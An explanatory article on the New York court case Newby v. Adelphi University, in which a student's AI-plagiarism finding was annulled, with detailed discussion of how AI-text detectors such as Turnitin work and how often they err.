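# Newby v. Adelphi University: a student's court victory over an AI plagiarism finding

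## What happened, and the terms needed to follow it

*Newby v. Adelphi University* is a New York court case about a university's finding that a student had used artificial intelligence to write an essay. In November 2024 Orion Newby, then in his first semester at Adelphi, submitted a paper for a history course, and his professor concluded that AI had written it and reported him. The university held Newby responsible, sent him to a workshop on plagiarism and refused his appeal. Newby, who has always denied using AI, sued in July 2025. On 28 January 2026 Justice Randy Sue Marber, in *Matter of Newby v Adelphi Univ* (2026), annulled the finding and ordered Adelphi to remove it from his record. She ruled that the finding lacked a rational basis and that the university had not followed its own rules. She did not decide who wrote the essay, although CBS News, in *Adelphi student Orion Newby sues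 over AI plagiarism accusation and wins*, reported that the court had found Newby did not use AI to cheat.

The penalty was mild for a dispute that ended in court. Newby had 30 days to complete the workshop, and the university would block his registration for classes if he missed the deadline. He and his parents worried more about the consequences of a second offence. According to Newsday, the Long Island newspaper that followed the case, these could have included suspension or expulsion.

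### The people and the university

Adelphi is a private university in Garden City, on Long Island. Newby enrolled there in August 2024, hoping to major in history, and joined Bridges to Adelphi, a paid programme of academic, social and vocational support for students on the autism spectrum or with related conditions. One of the programme's tutors helped him with the disputed essay. Newby has said that tutoring, both in the programme and at home, helped shape the writing style his professor found suspicious.

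Micah Oelze, the assistant professor who taught the course on world civilizations, made the accusation. He knew that Newby was in the Bridges programme. Two weeks later, after the university had ruled, he wrote to Newby and encouraged him to contest the result. Michael LaCombe, an associate professor of history, was Adelphi's academic integrity officer, who receives such accusations. He issued the university's finding and then answered the appeal against it, writing that a group of faculty had reviewed the matter. LaCombe declined to comment to Newsday and Oelze did not reply, so their views are known almost entirely from court papers. Newby and his family have given several interviews, as has their lawyer, Mark Lesko, a former acting US attorney.

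Oelze's accusation is called the violation report. LaCombe's notice of 3 December 2024, which held Newby responsible and sent him to the workshop, is the Determination, and the refusal of his appeal four days later is the Denial. Adelphi's Code of Academic Integrity deals with plagiarism and cheating and allows a student to appeal. Its Code of Conduct covers general discipline and contains a Student Bill of Rights, which includes an accused student's right to bring an adviser of their choice. Adelphi argued in court that only the Code of Academic Integrity governed Newby's case, while Newby also relied on the Code of Conduct.

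### AI detectors and plagiarism checkers

A plagiarism checker compares a student's text with a large collection of web pages, publications and earlier student papers, then marks each matching passage and identifies its source. A teacher can compare the two texts and judge whether the student copied, quoted properly or just used a common phrase. The student can examine the same texts and respond.

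An AI detector is software that estimates from a text's wording alone whether an AI model produced it. It cannot point to a source, because a chatbot such as ChatGPT composes new sentences on request and there is normally no original to find. "There's no smoking gun," Emily Isaacs, interim associate provost at Montclair State University in New Jersey, told Newsday. Igor Chirikov, who studies higher education at the University of California, Berkeley, said in an interview with the university's Maya L. Kapoor that evidence of plagiarism is easier to collect, while a professor who suspects AI may spend a long time trying to prove it. A student who did not use a chatbot also has little in the finished essay to prove it with.

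Turnitin, the company whose detector Oelze used, sells both kinds of software, which makes them easy to confuse. Its detector reports an AI score, the percentage of the text it classes as AI-written. Newby's essay scored 100%, so the detector classed all of it as AI-written. That does not mean there was a 100% probability that a machine wrote the essay, still less that Newby cheated. His parents ran the same essay through two other detectors, Grammarly's and ZeroGPT. According to Newby's written response to the accusation, both gave a 0% chance of AI authorship. At least one of the three programs was therefore wrong, but it is impossible to tell which from the scores alone.

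Grammarly is best known as a web-based writing assistant that corrects grammar, but it can also generate text. Oelze's violation report named it as the AI tool Newby had used, though he and Newby later disagreed about whether Newby had said he used it. Chirikov told Kapoor that students working in editing tools of this kind are often "just one click away from AI rewriting the whole piece." A student who says he used such a program may therefore mean either that it corrected his grammar or that it wrote text for him.

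A false positive occurs when a detector labels a human-written text as AI-written. The false positive rate is the share of human-written texts that are mislabeled this way. Turnitin puts its own rate at about 1%, which would mean roughly ten wrong labels for every thousand essays that students wrote themselves. The share of flagged students who are innocent is a different figure, though people often confuse the two. It also depends on how many AI-written essays the detector catches and on the base rate, the share of all submitted essays that AI wrote. If nobody in a class used AI, every flag in that class would be false, however low the false positive rate. A Turnitin spokeswoman told Newsday that the company describes its product to educators as "one, but not the only, tool".

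### What the court could do

Newby brought an Article 78 proceeding rather than asking a jury to decide whether he had written the essay. Under Article 78 of New York's civil procedure law, a person can ask a court to review a decision by a public body or by a private institution such as a college.

The law, which the New York State Senate publishes as *Section 7803* (2014), limits the questions a party may raise in such a review. They include whether the body failed to perform a legal duty, exceeded its powers, or reached its decision unlawfully or in a way that was "arbitrary and capricious". For student discipline at a private college, Marber explained, the questions are whether the college acted arbitrarily and capriciously and whether it substantially followed its own rules. A decision is arbitrary and capricious when the body made it without sound basis in reason or regard to the facts.

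A judge applying this test asks whether the college had a reasonable basis for its conclusion and followed the procedure it had promised its students, not what she would have concluded in the professor's place. A college can therefore lose even if its suspicion was correct, or win even if it was mistaken.

Under *Section 7806*, also from the New York State Senate, a court that rules for the student may annul the decision in whole or in part, modify it, or order the institution to take an action such as correcting a record. It may award money only as an incidental matter, so the procedure suits a student who wants his name cleared better than one who mainly wants damages.

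The case went to the Supreme Court, Nassau County. In New York, the Supreme Court is a trial court where cases of this sort begin, whereas in most of the United States a supreme court is the highest court. The New York State Unified Court System's *Court System Outline* lists two levels of appeal above this trial court: the Appellate Division, which has four regional departments, and the Court of Appeals, the state's highest court.

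### How common AI use was

Newby handed in his essay about two years after the release of ChatGPT, when AI was already common on American campuses. In the largest study from around that time, published in *Science* in May 2026, Chirikov and colleagues surveyed more than 95,000 students at 20 public research universities. They ran the survey in spring 2024, a few months before Newby enrolled. About two-thirds of the students said they used generative AI, and at least 9% of those users had cheated with it. Among daily users the figure was 26%. Chirikov told Kapoor that these numbers were conservative, since students had to recognise that a use was forbidden before reporting it as cheating. The survey did not include private universities such as Adelphi.

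Student use of AI has grown since. In Copyleaks' *2025 AI in Education Trends Report*, published in September 2025, 90% of about 1,100 US students said they had used AI for academic work, and 29% said they used it daily. Copyleaks sells AI detection, so it has a commercial interest in showing that AI use is widespread, but its figures are close to those of Gallup, which doesn't have that interest. Daily and weekly users together made up 53% of the students Copyleaks surveyed. Gallup's *AI Is Routine for College Students, Despite Campus Limits* found that 57% used AI in their coursework at least weekly in October 2025. Both figures include many uses that no professor would object to, such as asking a chatbot to explain a difficult passage.

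Misuse is harder to measure because people have to admit to it. In the newest independent attempt, Bruce Sacerdote and Mason Parris-Bacon of Dartmouth College surveyed 1,003 students across the country in September 2026, with the college's funding. Only 8% said they pasted AI text into assignments with little editing, but 50% thought their peers did, according to Dartmouth's summary (2026). Whitford (2026) reported in *Students Say They Don't Use AI in Harmful Ways, but Peers Do* that 23% said they drafted essays with AI, while 54% thought their peers did. The researchers think that some students are hiding their own cheating and that others may be overestimating everyone else's. Both explanations could be true, and the true rate probably lies somewhere in the wide range between the two figures. The suspicion has effects whatever the true rate is, since 70% of the students said that AI had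 made take-home work unfair.

Watson and Rainie (2026) surveyed 1,057 US faculty in late 2025 for *The AI Challenge*, a January report for the American Association of Colleges and Universities and Elon University. They found that 73% had dealt with academic integrity cases involving students' use of AI, and 33% had dealt with a lot of them. Only 31% used detection software. The sample was not scientific, so the percentages may not hold for American faculty as a whole. They also rest on professors' own accounts, which presumably include cases where a professor wrongly accused a student and never learned of the mistake.

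None of these surveys gives the base rate for an essay like Newby's, because they count people, not essays. Turnitin does count essays, and in July 2026 it announced in *US Higher Education Students Outsourcing Writing to AI at Twice the Rate* (2026) that 19.4% of US higher education submissions had an AI score above 80%. But that number comes from the company's own detector, so it includes any false positives and leaves out the AI-written essays the detector missed. Using it to judge how far to trust the detector would be circular.

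### The main events

The dates up to the ruling come from Marber's opinion, except for that of Adelphi's motion to dismiss, which Newsday reported.

- August 2024: Newby enrols at Adelphi and joins the Bridges programme.
- 7 November 2024: He submits the essay.
- 17 November 2024: Oelze gives it a zero.
- 20 November 2024: Oelze and Newby meet. Oelze files the violation report, and Newby sends LaCombe a written denial the same day.
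- 3 December 2024: LaCombe issues the Determination.
- 4 December 2024: Oelze emails Newby and suggests that he contest it.
- 5 December 2024: Newby asks for an appeal.
- 7 December 2024: LaCombe issues the Denial.
- 18 July 2025: Newby begins the Article 78 proceeding.
- 29 September 2025: Adelphi asks the court to dismiss it.
- 28 January 2026: Marber annuls the violation report and the Denial, rescinds the penalty and orders Adelphi to expunge Newby's record.
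- February 2026: News of the ruling spreads through the local and then the national press.

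## August to December 2024: the essay, the accusation and the university's decision

Newby began at Adelphi in August 2024 and took World Civilizations 1, Oelze's history course. In the syllabus, Oelze told students not to use tools such as ChatGPT "at all in this classroom, not even for brainstorming," according to court papers that Newsday quoted in October 2025. He later accused Newby of using AI to produce the essay, a more serious violation than brainstorming with it.

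Newby had chosen Adelphi partly for the Bridges programme, though it is unclear what his family paid for it. In the October article Newsday, citing the lawsuit, gave the price as more than $5,000 a year, and Newby's mother, Candace, mentioned a fee of about $5,000 on top of a year's tuition of about $49,000. In February 2026 Newsday, citing legal filings, gave the price as $5,000 a semester. The lower price seems more likely, since his mother was describing what the family had actually paid.

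Oelze wrote in court papers that Newby had been a "great student" but then handed in a three-paragraph essay that "sounded like AI-generated text." According to Newsday, Oelze messaged him, urging him to "give me your own take" and use his own voice. This can't have led to a formal finding, because LaCombe later treated the November essay as Newby's first violation. But by the time Newby submitted that essay, he had received a hint that his writing bothered Oelze, and Oelze was already watching for AI use.

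The disputed essay was for a different assignment. Newsday reports that it was about Christianity and Islam, while Roth (2025), in *Adelphi student sues university over allegations he used AI to write essay*, a report for the television station WABC, mentions only Christianity. Newby worked on it with a Bridges tutor and submitted it on 7 November. On 17 November Oelze gave it a zero, partly because he thought AI had written it. He also complained about its content, which was presumably the other reason for the grade.

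Newby received the zero three days before he and Oelze met to discuss the essay. In messages that Newsday quotes without dates, Newby told Oelze that he was working with tutors at Adelphi and at home and planned to go to the university's writing centre. "I work many hours on these assignments," he wrote, adding that he was finding it hard to watch his grades fall while he put in more time. Oelze replied that he wanted to set Newby up "for success in future history classes."

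### The professor's evidence and Newby's answers

Oelze filed the violation report on 20 November, the day of the meeting. Newsday cites that report for his remarks about voice and vocabulary. It cites court papers for most of his other complaints but does not say when he wrote them, so LaCombe may not have known about all of them when he dealt with the case. Adelphi told the court that Oelze had relied on his experience and judgement, having graded thousands of papers in ten years as a full-time professor.

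One item was the score from Turnitin's AI detector, which had classed 100% of the text as AI-written. Oelze said he had never seen a higher score, but that he had not treated it as "conclusive proof" on its own. According to *Autistic Adelphi University Student Accused By Professor of Using AI to Cheat*, an article on LongIsland.com, the violation report contained no details of how the program had reached its result. That left Newby with little to dispute except the score itself. He responded with the 0% results that his parents had obtained from Grammarly's detector and ZeroGPT. Anyone at Adelphi who had the essay could have repeated those checks.

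The family also told Roth that Adelphi's software had found similarities between the essay and material on the web, and that these were only Newby's list of citations. A plagiarism checker would report such similarities, not an AI detector, so the family may have seen reports from both or mixed them up. A list of citations could explain some matching passages, but not why a detector classed the whole essay as AI-written.

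Oelze also objected to the vocabulary, singling out "apostolic journeys", a phrase for the travels of Christian missionaries, as one of several that did not "reflect the vocabulary of a first-year student." In an essay on Christianity this is close to a technical term, and a student could learn it from a book or a tutor as easily as get it from a chatbot. Oelze also wrote that the essay lacked "the voice that I associate with Orion", or with any college student, and was "too advanced" for someone in his first year. These three complaints describe much the same impression, so together they are weaker than three independent findings would be.

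Newby responded to all of this by pointing to his tutoring. He told Roth that he had worked "15 to 20 hours with tutors" and had said so to Oelze. His mother described to Newsday how they went over his essays "sentence by sentence" looking for better wording, and recalled him filling several notebooks with handwritten notes. In the lawsuit, Newby argued that Adelphi had ignored how his disabilities, which include autism and a language processing disorder, affected the voice of the essay. Trapani (2025), in *Adelphi student accused of using AI on an assignment sues the school*, reported a stronger version of the claim, that the university had used his disability against him.

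This answer accepts part of what Oelze had noticed but gives a different cause. If tutors helped Newby rework the essay line by line, it would naturally sound less like what he wrote alone. Adelphi could have tested this explanation by asking the tutor, who worked in the university's own programme. Neither Marber nor Newsday mentions a statement from the tutor, or any sign that LaCombe saw the notebooks. Although a tutor can help too much, Oelze didn't accuse Newby of that.

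Oelze's remaining complaints were that the essay strayed from the focus of the course, lacked required details and referred to works he had not assigned. A chatbot given only the essay question may well produce a paper like this because it hasn't seen the course readings, but so may a student who misunderstands the assignment or looks things up elsewhere. Tutoring could explain an outside source, but it is harder to see why a student with that much help would leave out required details. Newsday reports no specific reply from Newby on that point.

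Newby offered to rewrite the essay, but Adelphi sent him to a workshop. A supervised rewrite might have produced new evidence. James Brusseau, a philosopher at Pace University who studies AI in higher education, told Newsday that a falsely accused student who redoes an assignment in front of a professor will perform well "and things will be fine." He was speaking generally, not about Adelphi. It may be less simple for a student who depends on tutors. An essay that Newby wrote alone under supervision would probably differ from a tutored one even if he had never used AI, and a suspicious reader could take the difference as confirmation that he had. A fairer test would have let him keep his usual support.

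### What Newby said about Grammarly

Oelze and Newby disagree about what Newby said when they met on 20 November. Oelze wrote in the violation report that Newby had denied fabricating the essay with AI but had told him "that he did use grammarly." Newby stated in his court petition that Oelze had asked whether he used Grammarly to write the essay, and that he had denied it. According to court papers described by Newsday, Newby says he instead told Oelze that a tutor had helped him with grammar.

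Both versions have some support. Oelze wrote his down the same day, long before the lawsuit, and Newby's fits with what he had written to Oelze about his tutors. They may also have misunderstood each other, since a professor thinking about software could easily hear "Grammarly" when a student says "grammar". Marber set out both versions and did not choose between them.

Even if Oelze's version is right, Newby had not admitted to the conduct alleged in the violation report, because he might have used Grammarly only for corrections. Using it for corrections could still have broken the syllabus ban, depending on whether Oelze had told the class that Grammarly counted as an AI tool. Adelphi University now tells students that revision tools like Grammarly are generative AI, and that using them can be a violation if an instructor prohibits it. This guidance accompanies a newer reporting process,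 so it does not show what Newby had been told in autumn 2024. His parents' use of Grammarly's detector does not show whether he used its writing assistant, which is a different tool.

### From the violation report to the Denial

Oelze recommended in the violation report that Newby take Adelphi's three-hour course on avoiding academic integrity problems. The file then went to LaCombe, and Newby sent him written objections the same day. Newby had also spoken to Oelze in person. Marber mentions no meeting with LaCombe and no hearing at any later stage.

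LaCombe issued the Determination 13 days later, on 3 December, but accounts differ on who made the decision. LaCombe wrote to Newby that "Oelze has found you responsible" for violating the Code of Academic Integrity, which would make it the professor's decision. Newsday reported that LaCombe ruled against Newby after reviewing what Newby and Oelze had submitted. Oelze thought the decision belonged to LaCombe's office and was surprised by the outcome.

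He explained this to Newby in an email on 4 December, after seeing the Determination. He wrote that he had expected LaCombe's team to consider the file and "make their own decision as to whether you were responsible" before giving Newby access to the workshop, but it seemed to him that "their system defaults you as responsible unless you contest the claim again." He advised Newby to send LaCombe an email, which could be brief, reminding him that Newby disagreed and that the essay "was not written with AI", and asking the academic integrity office to continue its own conversations about AI.

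In court, Newby's side called this email a disavowal of the accusation, and Marber held that it at least undermined the case against him. The wording also allows a weaker reading, because in the passages Marber quotes, Oelze doesn't write that he has changed his mind about the essay. The words "was not written with AI" are in a list of things for Newby to tell LaCombe, and Oelze may have meant them only as a summary of Newby's position. But if Oelze had still been certain, he would have had little reason to coach Newby on how to contest the finding. At the very least, he had expected someone else to weigh his accusation and doubted that anyone had.

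LaCombe had written in the Determination that Newby could appeal for "a reversal or modification" or to add information to the record. The appeal would go to LaCombe himself. Newby requested an appeal on 5 December. He wrote that Oelze had tried to be kind but had "made a big mistake", and that the penalty would "punish me for something I did not do." He also objected to the procedure, saying that he had not had a fair and impartial opportunity to be heard or an adviser of his choice, and that the Student Bill of Rights entitled him to both.

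LaCombe refused the request two days later, on 7 December. According to Newsday, he wrote that he had sent it to a group of faculty members, who "reviewed it carefully." The group had concluded that Oelze's "evidence and reasoning meet our standards of evidence", so the violation report would remain and Newby still had to attend the workshop. The conclusion he passed on concerned only the professor's evidence. In the sentences that Marber and Newsday quote, he didn't name the reviewers or mention the two 0% results, which Marber later found he had failed to consider.

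LaCombe offered Newby an appeal and Newby asked for one, so Newby's father, Hunter, was literally wrong when he told Roth that his son never had the chance to appeal. His claim is closer to the truth if it means that Newby never got to put his case to the people who reviewed it. Marber writes that LaCombe denied the "request for an appeal", which could mean either that he refused to open an appeal or that he considered one and rejected it. The faculty review suggests that he considered one.

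Oelze wrote to Newby again, after the refusal according to Newsday. He told him that professors "are honestly all struggling to learn how to discern AI use" from the work of students who have "internalized the generic writing style" common on the internet. This message goes further than the email of 4 December by describing how an honest student's essay could look machine-written. But Oelze was writing about professors and students in general, and the quoted words don't withdraw his accusation against Newby.

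### The workshop and the risk of a second finding

The penalty in the Determination was a plagiarism workshop, which Newsday describes as online. The 30-day deadline was 2 January 2025. Roth reported that Newby could not enrol in other classes until he had taken the course, but according to the wording Marber quotes from the Determination, his registration would be put on hold only if he missed the deadline.

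LaCombe called the workshop "nondisciplinary", but he also told Newby that the university would keep the violation report and the supporting evidence. That file was the more serious part of the outcome. Under Adelphi University's *Code of Conduct* (2022), repeat violations of the Code of Academic Integrity go to the Office of Student Conduct and Community Standards, which handles general discipline. The office considers all of a student's previous academic dishonesty cases when choosing a penalty. Penalties range from a warning or probation to suspension, usually for no more than a year, and expulsion, which includes a permanent campus ban.

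The worry about a second finding was reasonable, although it would not have led automatically to suspension or expulsion. Newby planned to major in history and had many more essays to write. If tutoring had shaped the style that Oelze distrusted, another professor might distrust it too. Candace Newby told Newsday that this risk left the family "no choice" but to sue.

### The two codes beside the procedure

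The 2022 text of the Code of Conduct was very probably in force that autumn. Adelphi University dates the code's last approval to 6 May 2022 and its last review to 9 May 2024. Adelphi's *Hearing Board and Faculty Advocate Training Module 1 Philosophy* (2025) still lists the effective date as 1 August 2022. The training slides link to a copy dated October 2024, so the code may have had small edits, but the passages Marber quotes are close to the 2022 wording.

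She quotes only the word "appeal" from the Code of Academic Integrity. The current text, on Adelphi University's *Academic Integrity* web page, is a later revision. Its definition of plagiarism mentions material from AI tools, and its procedure differs from the one Newby went through, so it does not show what the rules were in 2024.

The table sets Newby's case beside the rules in the Code of Conduct. Adelphi disputed that all of them applied to him.

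| Question | Newby's case | Code of Conduct, 2022 text |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides a first case? | LaCombe named Oelze as the one who had found Newby responsible; Oelze expected LaCombe's team to decide | The faculty member who reported the violation |
| How strong must the evidence be? | LaCombe wrote that it met "our standards of evidence" | Strong enough to make a violation more likely than not, after considering all relevant information |
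| What can the student see and say? | Newby met Oelze and sent LaCombe written objections | The student receives notice, hears the university's information and presents his account to a conduct officer or hearing board |
| Can he have an adviser? | Newby complained that he had none | Yes, one of his choice, at all meetings and hearings |
| Where can he turn if he disagrees? | To LaCombe, who refused the appeal after a faculty review | To the faculty member's supervisor in a first case; the Student Bill of Rights adds at least one level of appeal |

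Adelphi University's written policies give good support to Newby's argument that he was entitled to the full set of rights. Adelphi listed "academic misconduct matters" among the situations its Code of Conduct covers, and plagiarism among the behaviour it prohibits. Its policy page describes the code as the procedure for "all academic and non-academic disciplinary complaints". The opening lines of the Student Bill of Rights extend its eleven rights to "all matters investigated and resolved through the student conduct process", not just to cases under Title IX, the US federal law against sex discrimination in education, although several of the rights concern sexual assault and other crimes.

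Adelphi's best reply relies on the same phrase, "the student conduct process". If the reporting professor resolves a first violation and only repeat violations go to the student conduct office, a first case arguably never enters that process, and the right to an adviser never applies. The Code of Conduct also excludes disputes between students and faculty over grading, academic policy or the interpretation of a syllabus. Marber rejected Adelphi's view that only the Code of Academic Integrity applied, though that view was not frivolous on the wording alone.

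Adelphi's handling of the case doesn't easily fit this reading either. If the reporting professor was supposed to decide first cases, then Oelze was the decision-maker, and his email shows that he didn't know it. A student who disagreed with him could have gone to his supervisor, such as the department chair, yet LaCombe directed Newby to himself. The Code of Academic Integrity may have called for going to LaCombe instead.

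Another passage would have helped Newby if it covered him. According to Adelphi University, "all cases of academic integrity will be heard by a Hearing Board" with at least two faculty members and one student, and none of the faculty members may come from the department that taught the course. LaCombe, a history professor, could hardly have sat on such a board for a history essay. Given the rule on first violations, the passage probably refers only to cases that reach the conduct office, but it doesn't include that limit.

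Under the Code of Conduct, "harmless deviations" from the procedure do not invalidate a decision. Adelphi might have used that rule to excuse the missing adviser, if it could show that an adviser would have changed nothing. Leaving out the two detector results would be harder to call harmless, because they were Newby's direct answer to the 100% score.

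## What a detector score and a teacher's judgement can show

By December 2024 Adelphi had a 100% score from Turnitin's AI detector, scores of 0% from two other detectors, and a professor's opinion that the essay did not sound like a first-year student's work. This evidence could not settle who wrote the essay, but it had some value, which depends on how often detectors and readers are wrong. Researchers have tested both repeatedly since 2023, though seldom on essays like Newby's.

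### How Turnitin calculates its score

A chatbot writes by repeatedly picking a likely next word. Turnitin says that this makes AI text more consistently predictable than human writing, and that it trained its detector to recognise the difference. A finished essay contains little other evidence of AI use, unless the AI model's maker has added a text watermark, a hidden pattern that the maker can test for.

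In August 2024 Turnitin (2024) published a white paper on the version that very probably scored Newby's essay. The company had introduced that version in December 2023, and the release notes in Turnitin's *AI writing detection model* list no further change to how it classified English text until August 2025. It worked in five steps:

1. The software discards anything that is not ordinary prose, such as headings, lists and references. It needs at least 300 words of prose to continue.
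2. It divides the prose into overlapping passages of about five to ten sentences. Each passage starts one sentence later than the one before.
3. A trained classifier gives each passage a number from 0 (very unlikely to be AI-written) to 1 (very plausibly AI-written).
4. For each sentence, the software takes a weighted average of the numbers for all the passages that contain it. If the average is above a fixed threshold, it classes the sentence as AI-written.
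5. The AI score is the percentage of sentences classed as AI-written. If the result is between 1% and 19%, the report shows an asterisk instead of a number.

Turnitin trained the classifier in step 3 on roughly two decades of academic writing by people and on AI-generated text that the company made to mirror it. The classifier learned statistical patterns from these examples; nobody programmed it to look for particular words or sentence lengths. Turnitin concedes that individual predictions "may not always be explainable in simple feature-by-feature terms." Oelze therefore could not have explained why the software classed the essay as it did. He could have shared its report, which students see only if an instructor gives them a copy. The report highlights the sentences classed as AI-written, but with a score of 100% it would have highlighted every sentence the software evaluated.

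A score of 100% means that every evaluated sentence ended up above the threshold. A sentence that barely crosses it counts as much as one that scores close to 1. Newby's essay must have had at least 300 words of prose to receive a score. Turnitin warns that the result for a document of only a few hundred words is mostly "all or nothing", because the software evaluates a single passage with no overlapping ones to compare. A short essay that mixes human and AI writing can therefore come out as entirely AI-written. If Newby's essay was close to the minimum, his score reflected only one or two classifications.

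Turnitin changed its detector's design in October 2026. The detector now scores each sentence directly in the context of the surrounding text, which the company says makes it more accurate where a document switches between human and AI writing. Resubmitting Newby's essay today would test a different model from the one Oelze used.

### Turnitin's own error rates

Turnitin says its detector wrongly flags less than 1% of human-written papers, counting a paper as flagged if it scores above 20%. Before each update, the company tests the detector on more than 700,000 academic papers written before ChatGPT was released. The version in use in 2024 wrongly flagged 0.51% of 719,877 student papers, or about 3,700.

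No independent test comes near that size, and the papers were real student work. But the company chose the papers, ran the test and uses the results to adjust its model, so the test was not independent. The error rate also varies with the texts tested. The same version wrongly flagged nearly 0.9% of another collection of about 9,000 texts written by native speakers and learners of English, which is still under 1% but well above 0.51%.

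Outsiders have had trouble checking Turnitin's accuracy. Bloomberg's *Do AI Detectors Work?* reported that Turnitin declined to make its service available for testing and that it had given a false positive rate of 4% for single sentences. That is about ten times the sentence-level rates in the white paper, though the figures may measure different things.

Turnitin lets its detector miss more AI writing to keep false positives low. In the 2024 tests, the detector caught 91% of 2,970 documents that AI had written wholly or partly. It caught only 77% of texts by OpenAI's GPT-4, which was already more than a year old, and 78% of AI texts that a paraphrasing tool had reworded.

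The 1% false positive rate counts every human-written paper that scores above 20%. Only some of those papers score 100%, so a score of 100% should be stronger evidence of AI writing than a score of 25%. How much stronger is unclear, because the white paper gives no separate false positive rate for the highest scores. In short essays, the all-or-nothing effect would shrink the difference.

Turnitin advises teachers not to use the percentage as the sole basis for action. Its release notes carried a similar warning in December 2023, almost a year before Oelze filed his violation report. The company also says the detector may be misled by human writing that varies little in structure, repeats itself, or paraphrases without developing new ideas, which would describe many honest first-year essays.

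### How often a flag is right

The chance that a flagged essay was written by AI depends partly on the share of all essays that AI wrote. Suppose, for illustration, that AI wrote 5% of the essays at a college, and that a detector catches 85% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. Nobody knows the real numbers for Adelphi.

Out of 10,000 essays, 500 would be AI-written, and the detector would flag 425 of them. It would also flag 95 of the 9,500 human-written essays, so 425 of the 520 flags, or about 82%, would be correct. If the false positive rate were 5% instead of 1%, the detector would wrongly flag 475 essays, and only about 47% of flags would be correct.

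The next table repeats the calculation for other values, with the detector always catching 85% of AI-written essays.

| Share of essays that AI wrote | Flag is right if 0.5% of human essays are flagged | If 1% are flagged | If 5% are flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 63% | 46% | 15% |
| 5% | 90% | 82% | 47% |
| 20% | 98% | 96% | 81% |

Together, the 1% claim and Turnitin's counts of high scores limit the share of flags that could be false. Turnitin found that 19.4% of US college submissions scored above 80%, based on 33 million papers from October 2025 to April 2026. If no more than 1% of human-written papers score that high, at most about one in 19 of those high scores was a false positive. Scoop's *Turnitin Data Shows Transparency About AI Use Benefits Students And Educators* gives the share of English-language submissions scoring 80% or more as 3.3% between April and August 2023. At the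 same 1% rate, false positives could have made up almost a third of those high scores. The maximum for autumn 2024 presumably lay somewhere in between.

This calculation assumes that nothing else is known about the essay. A professor with good independent reasons for suspicion starts from a probability higher than the base rate, and one who has seen the student's drafts and notes may start from a lower one. The detector score does not include this evidence, so someone has to take it into account.

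Small error rates also add up over a degree. A student who submits 40 essays, each with an independent 1% chance of a wrong flag, has about a one in three chance of getting at least one. The errors probably fall mostly on students whose style the detector misclassifies, so the risk would be much higher for a few students and lower for most. A second flag against one of those few would be weak confirmation of the first.

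### When detectors disagree

A 0% from Grammarly's detector or ZeroGPT could count against Turnitin's 100%, but only to a degree. If a second detector missed 30% of AI-written texts and cleared 90% of human-written ones, it would clear about 128 of the 425 essays that the first detector flagged correctly and about 86 of the 95 that it flagged wrongly. The chance that AI wrote a flagged essay would fall from 82% to about 60% if the second detector cleared it, so AI would still be the more likely author.

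A third detector with the same error rates as the second, also reporting 0%, would lower the figure to about 33% if its errors were independent of the others'. If it always agreed with the second detector, the figure would stay at 60%.

Detectors' mistakes are correlated. *Who Wrote This?* (Schnell, 2026) recounts a 2023 test in which Weixin Liang and colleagues ran seven detectors on 91 essays that non-native speakers had written for TOEFL, an English exam. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61.3% of the essays. If their errors were independent, all seven would be expected to flag at most about three of the same essays, but they all flagged 18. Many detectors respond to similar features, especially predictable wording, so when one wrongly flags a plainly written essay, others are more likely to do the same.

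This could move the 60% figure in either direction. A human-written essay that Turnitin wrongly flagged is probably harder than average for a second detector to clear, so an honest student is less likely to get the 0% he needs. But a 0% would also be stronger evidence that he wrote the essay, because AI-written essays that Turnitin caught are probably easier than average to detect. Someone would have to run both detectors on the same large set of essays to find out which effect is bigger.

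Even well-regarded detectors disagree fairly often. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) compared two commercial products, Pangram and GPTZero, on 1,000 news articles, half of which Pangram had labelled as AI-written and half as human. GPTZero did not flag 108 of the 500 that Pangram had labelled as AI-written, and it flagged only 10 of the 500 labelled as human. Because detectors disagree this often, a single contrary result does not discredit a flag.

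Pratama (2025) chose ZeroGPT for *The accuracy-bias trade-offs in AI text detection tools* because it was among the top Google results for such tools, which may also be how many accused students find it. The strength of a 0% score from ZeroGPT as evidence of human writing depends mainly on how many AI-written texts it misses. Saha and Feizi (2025), in *Almost AI, Almost Human*, tested it on 300 human-written and 300 AI-written texts, and their figures imply that it missed roughly a third of the AI-written ones, close to the 30% in the example above. A score of exactly 0% may be stronger evidence than one just below the cut-off, but only if ZeroGPT seldom gives AI-written text a 0%, and the miss rate does not show that. Weighing the result from Grammarly's detector requires the same information about that tool.

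The number of detectors tried also matters. Someone who runs an essay through ten of them has a good chance of finding one that flags it and another that clears it, so accusers and accused students alike can pick the result that suits them. Agreeing on several detectors in advance, and acting only if all of them flag the essay, would reduce false positives but miss more AI-written essays. Because detectors share some of their mistakes, the reduction in false positives is smaller than multiplying their error rates would suggest. The University of Kentucky lists a 2025 paper by Hyatt and colleagues that applied a similar method to science students' writing.

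### Independent tests of 2025 and 2026

The best detectors have done very well in recent tests. For *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, Jabarian and Imas (2025) assembled 1,992 human-written passages from before 2020, including news, blogs, novels, résumés and restaurant reviews, and had four AI models write counterparts. Pangram wrongly flagged none of the novel excerpts or résumés and 0.75% of the restaurant reviews, its worst category. Two other commercial detectors, GPTZero and Originality.ai, wrongly flagged 1% or less of longer texts but exceeded 2% on some short reviews. An older open-source detector wrongly flagged 31% to 78% of human passages, depending on the category, so one detector's results are a poor guide to another's.

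Jabarian and Imas chose the best cut-off for each detector and each kind of text, using the same passages they tested the detectors on. Pangram's best cut-off ranged from 0.002 for restaurant reviews to 1 for novels. A professor uses the program at its default settings. Epoch AI, a research group, did the same when it tested the versions available in June 2026 on 495 passages of about 500 words by established bloggers, short-fiction authors and scientists. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of them, while Originality.ai flagged 19, mostly fiction. All three caught nearly everything that AI models wrote from a simple prompt, but they missed between 10% and 18% when the models imitated a particular author.

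*Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026) reports a test of Pangram on a much larger sample of human writing, 5,000 research abstracts. Pangram wrongly flagged one of them, a rate of 0.02%, with a plausible upper limit of 0.11%. It also missed many abstracts that AI had rewritten, from 27% in the social sciences to 45% in the health sciences.

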